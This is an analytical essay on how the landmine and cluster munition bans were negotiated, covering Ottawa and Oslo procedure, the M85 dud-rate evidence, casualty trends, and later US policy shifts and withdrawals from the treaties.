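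The rule also protected the draft, because any change to it needed 60 votes. African governments opposed concessions to the United States, and Velin writes that their bloc was large enough to deny any concession a two-thirds majority. Her list of participants includes only 26 African states, so they would have needed five more votes to block a change, which they could easily have found in the core group.

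Selebi, the chair, never called a vote. One participant told Velin that the chair could instead declare that "this is where the majority of the views are". A government that expected to lose a vote had little to gain from insisting on one, so the possibility of a vote was enough to let Selebi proceed without it.

The entry requirement may have been more important than the voting rule. If the 32 observers had been able to vote, a text would have needed 82 of 122 votes, and 41 objectors, such as the observers plus nine participants, could have blocked it. Velin's report names seven participants that supported some of the American demands or had serious doubts about the text: Australia, Germany, Japan, Kuwait, Spain, Venezuela and the United States itself. This is a worst case, since several observers were sympathetic and some of the seven signed the treaty. Still, a two-thirds rule in a conference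 open to everyone might well have produced a weaker text.

The requirement was also easy to meet formally, because an endorsement did not oblige a government to sign the treaty. Participants could still propose large exceptions, as the United States did.

### The American requests

The United States had followed the 1997 meetings as an observer. On 18 August, two weeks before the Oslo conference, it announced that it would participate fully. By then the main features of the draft had wide support, and other governments had been discussing them for six months.

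| What the United States wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| An exception for mines in Korea | Participants discussed it at length and refused; the United States later dropped it |
| A definition that permitted three mixed systems of antitank and antipersonnel mines | Participants refused |
| A nine-year delay for some obligations | Participants considered a general transition period, but Washington thought it insufficient |
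| A right to withdraw if attacked | The final text delays withdrawal until any armed conflict the state is fighting has ended |

President Clinton defended the exception for Korea by pointing to the 37,000 American troops there, who with their South Korean allies faced an army of one million 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that the mines did not add to the humanitarian problem because they lay in a demilitarised zone without villages. His case was reasonable for that border, but if the treaty had allowed one exception, other governments with tense borders could have asked for the same. The participants also rejected another state's earlier proposal to allow mines under "exceptional circumstances".

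The dispute over definitions concerned what counted as an anti-handling device. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* explains that the device had to be part of, linked to, attached to or placed under the mine it protected. The United States wanted to add "or near". Its systems scattered small antipersonnel mines around antitank mines to keep enemy soldiers from removing them, and the new wording would have reclassified those banned mines as permitted devices. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

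Clinton complained that the treaty permitted other countries' antitank systems but not those of the United States. He had a point, because both designs served the same military purpose. But someone can set off a separate antipersonnel mine without touching the antitank mine, and nobody could say how close the two had to be to count as "near" each other.

The United States was a little flexible about its requests, although the Institute for Policy Studies describes them as a package that Washington insisted on in full. It gave up the geographic exception for Korea and asked instead for the nine-year delay, which would have let it keep mines there in the meantime. Clinton and the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, also discussed by telephone whether the United States might drop every request except a long delay. The campaign and the strictest governments objected fiercely.

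Other governments got some of what they wanted. Chile, Spain and Finland had asked for much more time to destroy stockpiles, and the limit rose from three years to four. Britain won a change to the definition of an anti-handling device. The participants would bargain over deadlines and wording but not over the right to use antipersonnel mines.

Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the treaty to satisfy the United States would have gained one major power at most. The United States could have blocked the text in the CCW, which works by consensus, but here it withdrew on the last working day after concluding that it would lose a vote.

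On 17 September Clinton announced that he would not sign. He promised instead to stop using antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea by 2003 and to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. The conference adopted the treaty the next day.

### What the speed cost

One objection is that letting governments choose whether to join produced agreement by leaving out those whose conduct mattered most. The Arms Control Association's list of likely non-signatories included the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, both Koreas, Israel, Iran, Iraq, Egypt and Syria. The association also reported that nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories were considered unaffected by mines, although the affected ones included Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique.

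Russia told the Oslo conference that the text was an obstacle to a global ban because it ignored the legitimate interests of states that had not taken full part. A senior source told Velin that the details on definition and verification had shut out Russia, China and India and set a bad precedent. The Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* later rejected the treaty and the process behind it and called for "serious diplomacy" instead.

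Any government could join by endorsing the declaration, but this meant accepting the main conclusion in advance. A government that believed it needed mines on a dangerous border could not argue for them as a voting participant at Oslo.

The objection is a much weaker argument for the alternatives. Most of these governments could take part in the CCW or the Conference on Disarmament. The CCW had produced Amended Protocol II, and the Conference on Disarmament had not agreed to start negotiating. Rutherford (1999) lists consensus, the support of major powers and a slow process that may last decades among the usual features of treaty negotiations. Waiting for the major powers would have meant accepting that timescale with no assurance of a ban.

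Supporters replied that absent states might join later or follow the rules without joining. Wurst gives the example of France and China, which joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nearly 25 years after it opened for signature. This comparison makes the mine ban look stronger than it was, because the United States and the Soviet Union had backed the nuclear treaty from the start. The ICRC offered a closer parallel in the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which the great majority of states went on to observe even though two major powers had voted against it. Whether the same has happened with mines depends on what the absent powers did after 1997.

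Speed also affected the quality of the treaty's text. Short argues that the process left NGOs too little time to debate changes among themselves, including the exemption for anti-handling devices. The treaty does not define "vehicle", so it is unclear whether a mine designed to go off under a bicycle is legal. Only governments can ask for an investigation, and she notes that none had used the equivalent power under a human rights agreement.

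Slower talks might not have fixed these problems. The CCW spent more than two years on its definition and still settled on "primarily designed". But negotiators at Oslo plainly left some gaps for later. Governments could not agree how many mines each army might keep for training deminers, so the treaty allows "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Several governments took this to mean one or two thousand, while Italy reportedly suggested that it might keep 200,000.

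## What made a cluster munition ban possible between 2003 and 2008?

The Mine Ban Treaty came into force in March 1999. Later that month, NATO aircraft began bombing Yugoslavia, partly with cluster munitions. In 2008, 107 governments agreed to ban those weapons too, including Britain, which had used them in that war.

The ban became possible because the 2006 war in Lebanon convinced many governments that the CCW would not deal with cluster munitions soon enough, and because Norway gave them somewhere else to negotiate. The ban was also stronger than several of them had intended. The drafters prohibited all cluster munitions, so any government that wanted to keep a type had to show why it was acceptable, which was very difficult given the evidence from Lebanese gardens and olive groves.

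### From Kosovo to Lebanon

The United States used cluster munitions in Yugoslavia in 1999, in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, and in Iraq in 2003. Borrie reports that after criticism over Kosovo, the US Air Force tried to avoid dropping them near populated areas. But the US Army held about 88% of American submunitions, and ground forces fired many of them in Iraq. The Cluster Munition Coalition, founded in November 2003, asked governments only to stop using the weapons until they had solved the humanitarian problems.

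Belgium became the first country to ban cluster munitions, with a law that its parliament passed in stages in late 2005 and early 2006. Norway's new coalition government had promised in October 2005 to take international action on them. The movement towards a ban therefore began before the 2006 war in Lebanon, but the war made it much larger.

That war lasted 34 days in the summer of 2006. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) cites an estimate from the UN clearance centre in southern Lebanon that Israel fired about four million submunitions. The centre thought a failure rate of 25% was realistic, which would have left about a million unexploded. Both numbers are rough because the centre took the total from Israeli press reports.

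At the CCW's review conference in November, twenty-five governments called for an agreement to prohibit cluster munitions that posed serious hazards, for example because they were unreliable or inaccurate. Britain instead worked out a text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The conference adopted this text, which committed the parties only to more discussion of how existing law applied. Norway had prepared for this outcome, and before the delegates went home, its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a conference in Oslo to start work on a ban.

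### A promise with the hard question left open

Norwegian officials hoped that about 30 governments would come to Oslo in February 2007, and 49 did. Of these, 46 promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Japan, Poland and Romania declined. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil stayed out of the Oslo Process throughout.

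The declaration's wording let governments with conflicting aims make the same promise. Mexico wanted a total ban, while Britain and other NATO members expected to give up old types and keep newer ones. Norway's letter of invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, which implied that others did not, but the declaration dropped the word. Several NATO governments were still consulting their capitals on the last morning, and a fight over definitions might well have lost their support.

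| Date | Place | Governments | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | Oslo | 49 | Promise of a treaty by the end of 2008 |
| May 2007 | Lima | 68 | First discussion text |
| October 2007 | Belgrade | 37 | Views of affected countries and survivors |
| December 2007 | Vienna | 138 | New definition; M85 study |
| February 2008 | Wellington | 124 | Draft treaty forwarded to Dublin |
| May 2008 | Dublin | 107 | Negotiation and adoption |

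As more developing countries joined the talks, opinion shifted against exceptions, because most of these countries owned no cluster munitions and saw no reason to exempt any. About 15 governments, mainly American allies, worked together to exempt the types they wanted to keep. Diplomats called this group the "Like-minded", which is confusing because in other disarmament talks the term usually means the governments pushing for a ban.

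### Reversing the burden of proof

A treaty could ban only the types of cluster munitions that caused unacceptable harm, or it could ban all cluster munitions and list exceptions. The two approaches differ most over weapons that nobody had proved either harmful or acceptable, which would stay legal under the first and become illegal under the second.

In 2007 most of the doubt concerned submunitions with a self-destruct device. Manufacturers and governments held the test data and seldom published it. The British government had not collected evidence from the field either, according to Article 36's *Out of Balance*, a critique of British policy. It did not even record the type and origin of the submunitions found during disposal work, yet its officials dismissed other organisations' evidence as unproven. As long as opponents of the weapon had to prove harm, a government could benefit from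 not collecting evidence, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the weapon's owner.

The Lima text defined a "prohibited cluster munition", which the governments seeking exceptions took to mean that other cluster munitions would stay legal. In October 2007 the coalition's coordinator, Thomas Nash, urged the governments running the process not to divide the weapons into good and bad types. The draft that Austria circulated in November dropped the phrase about unacceptable harm and defined a cluster munition as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions. Below the definition, it left three blank spaces for exclusions under the words "It does not mean the following".

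France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain tried at Vienna to exempt accurate and reliable weapons from the ban. They quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had long criticised "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The ICRC answered that the phrase described virtually every cluster munition used so far, and that it had never meant the phrase as a test for exceptions.

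The same group tried to get its proposals into the draft at Wellington, but the chair, Don MacKay of New Zealand, refused to negotiate the text there. The meeting sent the draft to Dublin as the "basic proposal" and put the amendments in a separate compendium. Changing the draft would have required a two-thirds majority, under a rule carried over from the landmine talks. That meant 72 votes if all 107 governments voted, and the group had about 15.

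### The M85 in tests and in the field

The M85 was an Israeli submunition weighing about 300 grams, and specialists widely regarded it as the most reliable of its kind. If it did not explode on impact, a slow-burning charge was supposed to set it off seconds later. Manufacturers and governments claimed failure rates below 1% or 2% for submunitions with such a device. Similar test results had persuaded Norway to buy them, according to the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid.

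King and colleagues measured how often M85 submunitions had failed to explode in Lebanon. Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid. They confirmed 19 strike sites and studied six in detail. An artillery shell carries 49 of these submunitions, so they counted the empty shells and tail parts on the ground to work out how many submunitions had fallen. They then compared that number with the number of unexploded ones that clearance teams and the Lebanese army had found, which gave firm results at three sites.

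| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Unexploded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aytarun, east | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Aytarun, south-east | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |
| Together | 8 | 392 | 42 | About 11% |

If 10,000 submunitions were fired, the load of about 204 shells, 100 to 200 would remain unexploded at the claimed failure rate of 1 to 2%, and about 1,000 at a rate of 10%. Britain fired 102,802 M85 submunitions in Iraq in 2003. Its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 unexploded. A Norwegian disposal expert who worked there recalled two to four unexploded submunitions per shell, which would mean about 4,000 to 8,000 in total.

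The sample is biased, because a site could enter the study only if someone had reported unexploded submunitions there. But this can't explain the whole gap. For the true rate to be 1%, those 42 failures would have to come from 4,200 submunitions, which would require about 78 more shells whose submunitions all exploded. The researchers also excluded shells that had failed to open properly. Including them would have raised the rate at Bafliyah to 25%.

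The exact figure is less certain because it comes from only eight shells, fired by one army in one war. Another clearance organisation estimated 1.5 to 3% at a different site, though it expected a fuller search to find more. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study, and Østern was also a co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition. The results show convincingly that the M85 failed far more often than its owners claimed, but they don't establish an average failure rate for all M85s.

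Tests also explained much of the difference. In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 M85 submunitions onto flat, hard gravel, and 104 failed, a rate of 1.11%. The impact fuse worked so well on that surface that the back-up self-destruct device accounted for only 26 explosions. Without it, the failure rate would still have been just 1.38%. The test therefore provided very little evidence of how the device would perform on soft or overgrown ground. The device could not work unless the submunition had armed properly, and it relied on the same detonator as the impact fuse.

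Some suppliers quoted a "hazardous dud rate" instead, which counted only the failed submunitions that had armed. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid, 350 of 5,000 submunitions fail, a rate of 7%, but only 35 of those are armed, so the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%. Rough handling can still arm and detonate the unarmed duds.

Even a true failure rate of 1% might not have been low enough. Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* compares 500 ordinary bombs with 500 cluster bombs that each hold 202 submunitions. At a 5% failure rate, the ordinary bombs leave 25 unexploded items and the cluster bombs leave 5,050.

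Borrie thinks this study had more immediate effect than any other in the Oslo Process. He attended the talks, and Norway funded his history, so he was close to the people he was judging. The timing also limits his claim, because Austria had circulated its draft with the blank spaces about three weeks before the study appeared. But Dullum had already told an ICRC expert meeting in Montreux in April that the M85's failure rate in Lebanon was probably above 5%. The full study mainly helped the drafters defend their earlier decision to reverse the burden of proof.

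Lithuania, which has left the treaty, revived the argument in 2024, saying that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms were now available. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) replies that no new submunition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions.

### What the casualty studies added

While Belgium was debating its law, the aid group Handicap International noticed that nobody had studied the worldwide effects of cluster munitions separately from those of other weapons. With Norwegian funding, it published a preliminary report, *Fatal Footprint*, on 2 November 2006, days before the CCW conference. The report got plenty of press coverage, but the conference still adopted the weak British text.

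The full study, Handicap International's *Circle of Impact* (2007), came out before the Lima meeting. It confirmed 13,306 recorded casualties and estimated the real total at 55,000 to 100,000. Almost 98% of the recorded casualties were civilians, most of them poor. The preliminary report had found the same share, and when the organisation expressed shock at it, a military representative asked, "Why are you surprised?"

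The 98% probably overstates the civilian share, since aid groups hear about injured farmers more readily than about injured soldiers. The count also covered only 13 to 24% of all victims, if the estimate of total victims is right. But even large errors would leave civilians as the great majority, which was never as clear for landmines during wartime.

The total was lower than most estimates for mines, which shifted the argument towards prevention. Campaigners for the landmine ban had described a disaster already under way in dozens of countries. Cluster munitions had contaminated fewer places, but many more governments stockpiled them, so a ban could prevent most of the harm. Borrie credits the research with drawing in governments that had taken no interest before. Twenty-two affected countries took part in the Belgrade meeting, where survivors spoke for themselves.

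### The American case for technical limits

The United States accepted that unexploded submunitions were a problem. In 2001 its defence secretary, William Cohen, ordered that new submunitions entering service from the 2005 budget year should fail less than 1% of the time. In December 2007 Congress barred exports of types with a higher failure rate and renewed the limit in the next two years, according to Human Rights Watch. By mid-2007 American diplomats were willing to negotiate on cluster munitions within the CCW, though not on a ban.

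Opponents of a ban argued that the danger after a war was "episodic" and manageable, and that other unexploded weapons posed a greater danger worldwide. They added that ordinary bombs would do more damage to the surroundings in many attacks. They also doubted that a treaty could achieve much without the main producers and users. NGOs estimated that the United States held 700 million to one billion submunitions. Lowering the failure rate of these from 10% to 2% would leave 80,000 fewer unexploded for every million fired, whereas a ban that the United States did not join would have no direct effect on them.

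This case was weak because neither the technology nor the CCW could deliver the promised results. One American rocket, which carried 404 submunitions, could not meet the 1% standard, and the Pentagon appears to have granted it a waiver allowing up to 4% of them to fail at some ranges. A volley of 12 such rockets could leave more than 190 unexploded submunitions and still comply with the waiver. At Montreux, China opposed technical improvements altogether, and Russia accepted neither those nor new restrictions on use.

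In November 2007 the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal", largely because the Oslo Process was overtaking them. Their working definition in January 2008 contained about 20 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The CCW still has no protocol on cluster munitions.

### How Britain came round

Britain joined the Oslo Process to influence it. Its officials called the cluster munitions they would give up "dumb" and defended the M85 and the M73, a submunition that Apache helicopters fire in rockets. When a 2005 trial of the M85 produced a failure rate of 2.3%, the defence ministry combined it with an earlier figure of 0.74% and reported 1.9%.

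Campaigners concentrated on ministers. In January 2008 they and sympathetic members of parliament met the foreign, defence and development secretaries, but the defence secretary, Des Browne, still insisted on keeping the M85. On 19 May, as the Dublin conference opened, *The Times* printed a letter from retired generals who wanted all remaining stocks scrapped. A poll commissioned by the campaigners found that nearly 80% of British adults favoured a ban. On 21 May the prime minister, Gordon Brown, ordered a review of the weapons, and on 28 May he announced that Britain would support a ban on all of them.

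Domestic politics mattered, since Brown's party had just lost a parliamentary seat and needed good news. But Britain's bargaining position had also changed. It could have blocked a ban by itself in the CCW, but the Irish hosts in Dublin knew they would get a treaty with or without Britain, so it could only choose whether to join. By then it had also obtained most of what it wanted on joint operations with the United States, which may have made the weapons easier to give up.

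Other owners had begun to doubt the value of their stocks. *Cluster weapons* (2008), from FFI, the Norwegian defence research establishment, examined how far other weapons could replace cluster munitions in their three main jobs: attacking troops, attacking armoured vehicles and keeping an enemy from firing. A French official told Borrie that an internal review had found most of France's stock to be of limited use, so the ban took away weapons that French forces could largely do without.

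### The exceptions

Negotiators easily filled the first two blanks in the draft with items such as flares and devices that produce only electronic effects. The third became the treaty's narrow exemption for weapons with a few target-seeking submunitions, and a self-destruct device alone was not enough to qualify a weapon for it.

| Weapon | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| M85 shell (Israel, Britain and others) | Banned | 49 small submunitions |
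| M73 rocket (Britain) | Banned | Does not seek out single targets |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon (United States) | Banned | Ten or more submunitions, each under 4 kg |
| SMArt 155 (Germany) and BONUS (France and Sweden) | Allowed | Two target-seeking submunitions |
| APACHE runway weapon (France) | Allowed | Submunitions above the treaty's 20 kg limit |

The limits suited the governments negotiating the treaty. France asked for the upper weight limit because of APACHE, while the American weapon fell outside the exception, although it reportedly met the 1% standard and armed forces had hardly used it. The distinction still has a humanitarian basis, because a shell with two submunitions can leave at most two unexploded. Some campaigners, who had worked under a banner reading "NO exceptions", felt their negotiators had conceded too much. In return, nearly every cluster munition then in service became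 illegal for the treaty's members, with no transition period for continued use.

### Fighting alongside states that keep the weapon

American diplomats warned their allies that the draft treaty could make joint operations a crime. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes this as almost the last issue to be settled. Allied governments feared that their soldiers might be prosecuted if an American unit beside them used cluster munitions. Norway, also a NATO member, was less concerned because allies already fought together while bound by different treaties.

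Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions helped make the ban possible by allowing members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use the weapons. Members must tell those partners about their own obligations under the treaty and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. A member may not use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when that member alone controls the choice of munition.

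Britain also wanted explicit permission to host such forces, because it was legally responsible for American bases on its territory that probably stored cluster munitions. Many delegations saw this as a way around the ban, and the final text does not mention hosting. The campaigners asked for tighter wording on what assistance was forbidden, but Canada refused any further change. Article 21 allowed close American allies to join but left unclear how much help they may give.

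### What the Oslo Process took from the landmine talks

Norway and its partners copied much of the Ottawa method. A core group of seven governments (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) ran the process and set a deadline in advance. Governments had to endorse a declaration before they could negotiate in Dublin. Many of the people involved, including campaigners and Norwegian officials, had also worked on the Mine Ban Treaty.

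The campaign against cluster munitions had less time than the landmine campaign and was trying to ban a less familiar weapon. It built up a paid central staff and aimed its publicity at particular ministers and meetings, partly because the huge London march of February 2003 had failed to stop the invasion of Iraq. It also had to win a technical argument, because in 2007 several governments said that a harmless cluster munition already existed. Landmine campaigners could concede that mines were useful and still call for a total ban, but the cluster munition campaign needed fieldwork on the M85, which had no real equivalent in 1997.

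Canada had waited for the CCW to finish its weak protocol on mines before starting talks on a mine ban, but the Oslo Process ran alongside CCW talks on cluster munitions. That gave reluctant governments a forum to fall back on if the ban went too far for them. By April 2008 even they could see that the CCW was unlikely to produce much, and the Dublin conference opened a month later.

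## Do bans made without the major military powers reduce harm, and do they last?

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The governments that joined have mostly complied. They destroyed their stocks and stopped making the weapons, and very few have used them since. Recorded casualties fell for about a decade after 1999 but rose again with new wars, and it is hard to tell how much of the fall the treaties caused.

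No country left either treaty until 2025, when countries near Russia began leaving. The war in Ukraine explains these departures better than the speed of the original talks does, although Russia's absence from both treaties made leaving easier to justify.

### What the members gave up

Ninety-four members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). That is about a fifth of the 250 million or more that campaigners thought governments held in 1999. The campaign group Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions and 179 million submunitions. NGOs had estimated that the United States alone held at least 700 million submunitions.

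A government can't use, sell or give away weapons it has destroyed, even if it changes its mind later. In *Stigmatizing Cluster Munitions*, Hunt (2020), a campaigner, treats each submunition destroyed as a life, limb or livelihood saved. That overstates the benefit, because armies never fire most of what they store.

Mine production has shrunk too. The campaign still lists 12 countries that make antipersonnel mines or have not promised to stop, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing them. More countries make cluster munitions. Mines Action Canada names nine with new production in 2025–26, including China, Russia, Israel, Poland and South Korea, and none of the nine belongs to the cluster munition treaty.

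Clearance has been slower than the negotiators hoped. The Mine Ban Treaty gave members ten years to clear their land, but 26 of the 32 that still have deadlines have been working on it for 20 years or more. Members released about 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, 80% of it through surveys that found no reason to search the ground. These releases help farmers, but they partly reflect corrections to earlier overestimates of how much land was dangerous. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

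Members have complied almost perfectly with the cluster munition ban. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since states adopted the treaty in 2008. Members' compliance with the landmine ban is good, with serious exceptions. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still hold mines. Ukraine has also used antipersonnel mines in its war with Russia.

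Cambodia may also have violated the mine ban treaty. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodian forces of laying new mines along their disputed border, where several Thai soldiers later lost a foot or leg. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its own side. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) cites a British-based mine expert who judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Thailand asked for an explanation through the treaty's procedure. Thailand also used cluster munitions in Cambodia that year. It has never joined the treaty that bans them.

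### Did casualties fall?

The campaign counts the people killed or injured each year by mines and other explosives left behind by war. The count fell steeply in the treaty's first decade and has gone up and down since.

| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| Around 1999 | More than 8,000 |
| 2008 | About 5,000 |
| 2016 | 8,605, as first published |
| 2020 | 7,093 |
| 2022 | 4,709 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
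| 2025 | 6,929 |

The campaign recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024, an average of about 6,400 a year. The 2025 figure is higher than this average over the treaty's lifetime.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that casualties rise and fall with the number and brutality of wars, after a delay, and that the treaty has little to do with the trend. On this view, casualties fell in the 2000s because the wars of the 1980s and 1990s had ended. The think tank also doubts that joining the treaty changes what governments do. Sri Lanka used huge numbers of mines in its civil war and joined in 2017, eight years after its government won.

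The recent figures fit this account fairly well. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria for 2025, together half of the world total. That total rose by 650 from the year before, with Syria accounting for 587 of the increase as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar's recorded number fell by 138 but was still the highest of any country.

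The difference in casualties between members and non-members of the treaty mostly reflects the wars in Myanmar and Syria. In 2024 the campaign recorded an average of about 18 casualties per member state and about 100 per non-member, but Myanmar and Syria accounted for 90% of the non-members' casualties. The other non-members averaged only about ten each.

Who lays the mines is better evidence. Colombia, Mali and Nigeria are all members fighting armed groups, and in 2024 and 2025 the campaign found new mines laid by those groups but none laid by the three governments. The army of Myanmar, which is not a member, has laid mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999. Membership seems to stop national armies from laying mines in civil wars. It does much less to stop rebels, who can make their own. In 2024, 46% of casualties were in member states.

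### What the totals include

The 2025 figure of 6,929 covers all types of mines, unexploded submunitions, and other abandoned or unexploded munitions. The 2024 breakdown shows how much each category can contribute.

| Device | Casualties in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made antipersonnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Other explosive remnants of war | 1,431 | 23% |
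| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 12% |
| Unidentified mine or remnant | 255 | 4% |
| Antivehicle mines | 157 | 3% |
| Unexploded submunitions | 58 | 1% |

The Heritage Foundation criticized the 2016 casualty total, of which factory-made antipersonnel mines caused under 9%. It also traced that year's jump to unidentified devices. Casualties from these devices rose from 1,410 to 3,843, almost all of them in Yemen and Libya. Many of the devices were probably dud bombs, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover.

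The criticism was fair, but it is weaker now. Recorded casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines rose from 439 in 2020 to 1,540 in 2024. The treaty also covers improvised mines that a person can set off, and the campaign believes most improvised mines work that way. If all of them do, banned weapons caused at least 58% of all casualties recorded in 2024. The exact share can't be determined because investigators usually can't tell after an explosion how sensitive the fuse was.

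The counts also depend heavily on who is able to report. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. Five months later, after more research, the figure was two and a half times as high. In Ukraine the campaign's total of 293 for 2024 is close to the United Nations' 283, but the campaign suspects that both counts miss many of the same victims.

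Cluster munitions caused at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, including at least 927 in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties, and submunitions that had failed to explode earlier caused the other 117. The landmine total also includes casualties from unexploded submunitions. If those people are counted only once, the combined total is 7,875.

The 946 attack casualties are harder to interpret than the 117, because if those armies had given up cluster munitions, they might have fired ordinary shells at the same places and killed some of the same people. The Heritage Foundation argues similarly that a large bomb might well have done more damage in Syria. This argument is weaker for remnants, because a cluster munition usually leaves far more duds than an ordinary bomb does.

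### Did the treaties restrain states that never joined?

Bower, who traced how campaigners won concessions on mines from the United States, argues that the treaties changed even the behaviour of states that hadn't joined them. Hunt makes a similar case for cluster munitions. Governments accused of using them tend to deny it, and some representatives of non-members privately asked campaigners to stop drawing attention to use that had really happened. The account of these requests is a campaigner's anecdote, but it suggests that those governments at least feared the publicity.

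The United States is the best test, because it had the means to ignore both bans and no legal duty to follow them. For about two decades, its conduct supported Bower's argument. It exported no antipersonnel mines after 1992. In June 2014, according to a report at the time by Just Security, a law and policy site, it banned their production and acquisition and said it was working towards joining the treaty. It used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and, according to Hunt, only once more by 2020, in Yemen in 2009. It was one of the three largest donors to mine action in 2024.

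The restraint on mines then became a matter of party politics. In January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled the limits on use outside Korea, and the White House said the limits could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". The new policy also let the military produce mines again and senior commanders authorise their use, according to FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group. President Biden restored most of the limits in June 2022. But in November and December 2024 his administration announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, against its own policy.

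On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew the rules that put Biden's landmine policy into effect. In a memo, he gave officials 90 days to recommend a new policy. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that one aim was to remove geographic limits on use. Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier" in a very dangerous period.

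The United States has loosened its limits on cluster munitions in the same way. A 2008 policy would have banned the use of any type with a failure rate above 1% after 2018. The Pentagon essentially reversed it in November 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions*, the new policy lets commanders use less reliable types in extreme situations and sets no deadline for replacing them.

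The Pentagon has since started buying new cluster munitions. On 30 September 2025 it gave Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, a contract worth up to $829.1 million for a new artillery shell, the XM1208. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), two members of Congress, demanded details after the press revealed the deal in February 2026. In December 2025 the US Army looked for American companies that could make 30,000 of the shells a year, according to the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. In 2026 the US government disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine.

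The stigma against cluster weapons stopped a private company from pursuing the shell, but not a state-owned one. The Intercept (2026) reports that the private Israeli company Elbit acquired an earlier version, the M999, in 2018. Elbit needed investors' money, and after a backlash from those in countries that had signed the treaty, it cancelled the shell and promised to make no cluster weapons. The Israeli government had meanwhile set up Tomer, a state-owned company with no such restriction, and the US Army adopted the shell under a new name. Investors had no leverage over Tomer because it belonged to the state and had a foreign army as its customer.

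By Hunt's figures, the number of financial institutions backing cluster munition producers fell from 166 to 88 between the 2017 and 2018 reports, and their investments fell from $31 billion to $9 billion. Part of that drop came because two companies stopped making the weapons, which removed all their investors from the list at once.

Bower's argument therefore holds for a long period in which the United States had little need for either weapon. The treaties made using them politically damaging, so the United States mostly avoided it. US restraint weakened once officials expected to fight a large army or wanted to help Ukraine fight one. Russia's record is worse. It has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, and since 2023 it has been the only country to vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty.

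### The withdrawals

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. According to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, no state had previously withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Lithuania cited threats from Russia, according to the news site Common Dreams. Five countries then left the Mine Ban Treaty, which requires six months' notice.

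| State | Treaty | Notice given | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The mine treaty had 166 members before these departures and now has 162, including Lebanon, which has since joined. The loss is small in number, but Finland, Lithuania and Poland have all indicated that they will make antipersonnel mines again.

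On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had greatly increased, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they use. Finland's prime minister said on 1 April that his country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for a changing situation. Both statements reflect the complaint that Russia is free to lay mines anywhere along these borders while treaty members are barred from responding in kind.

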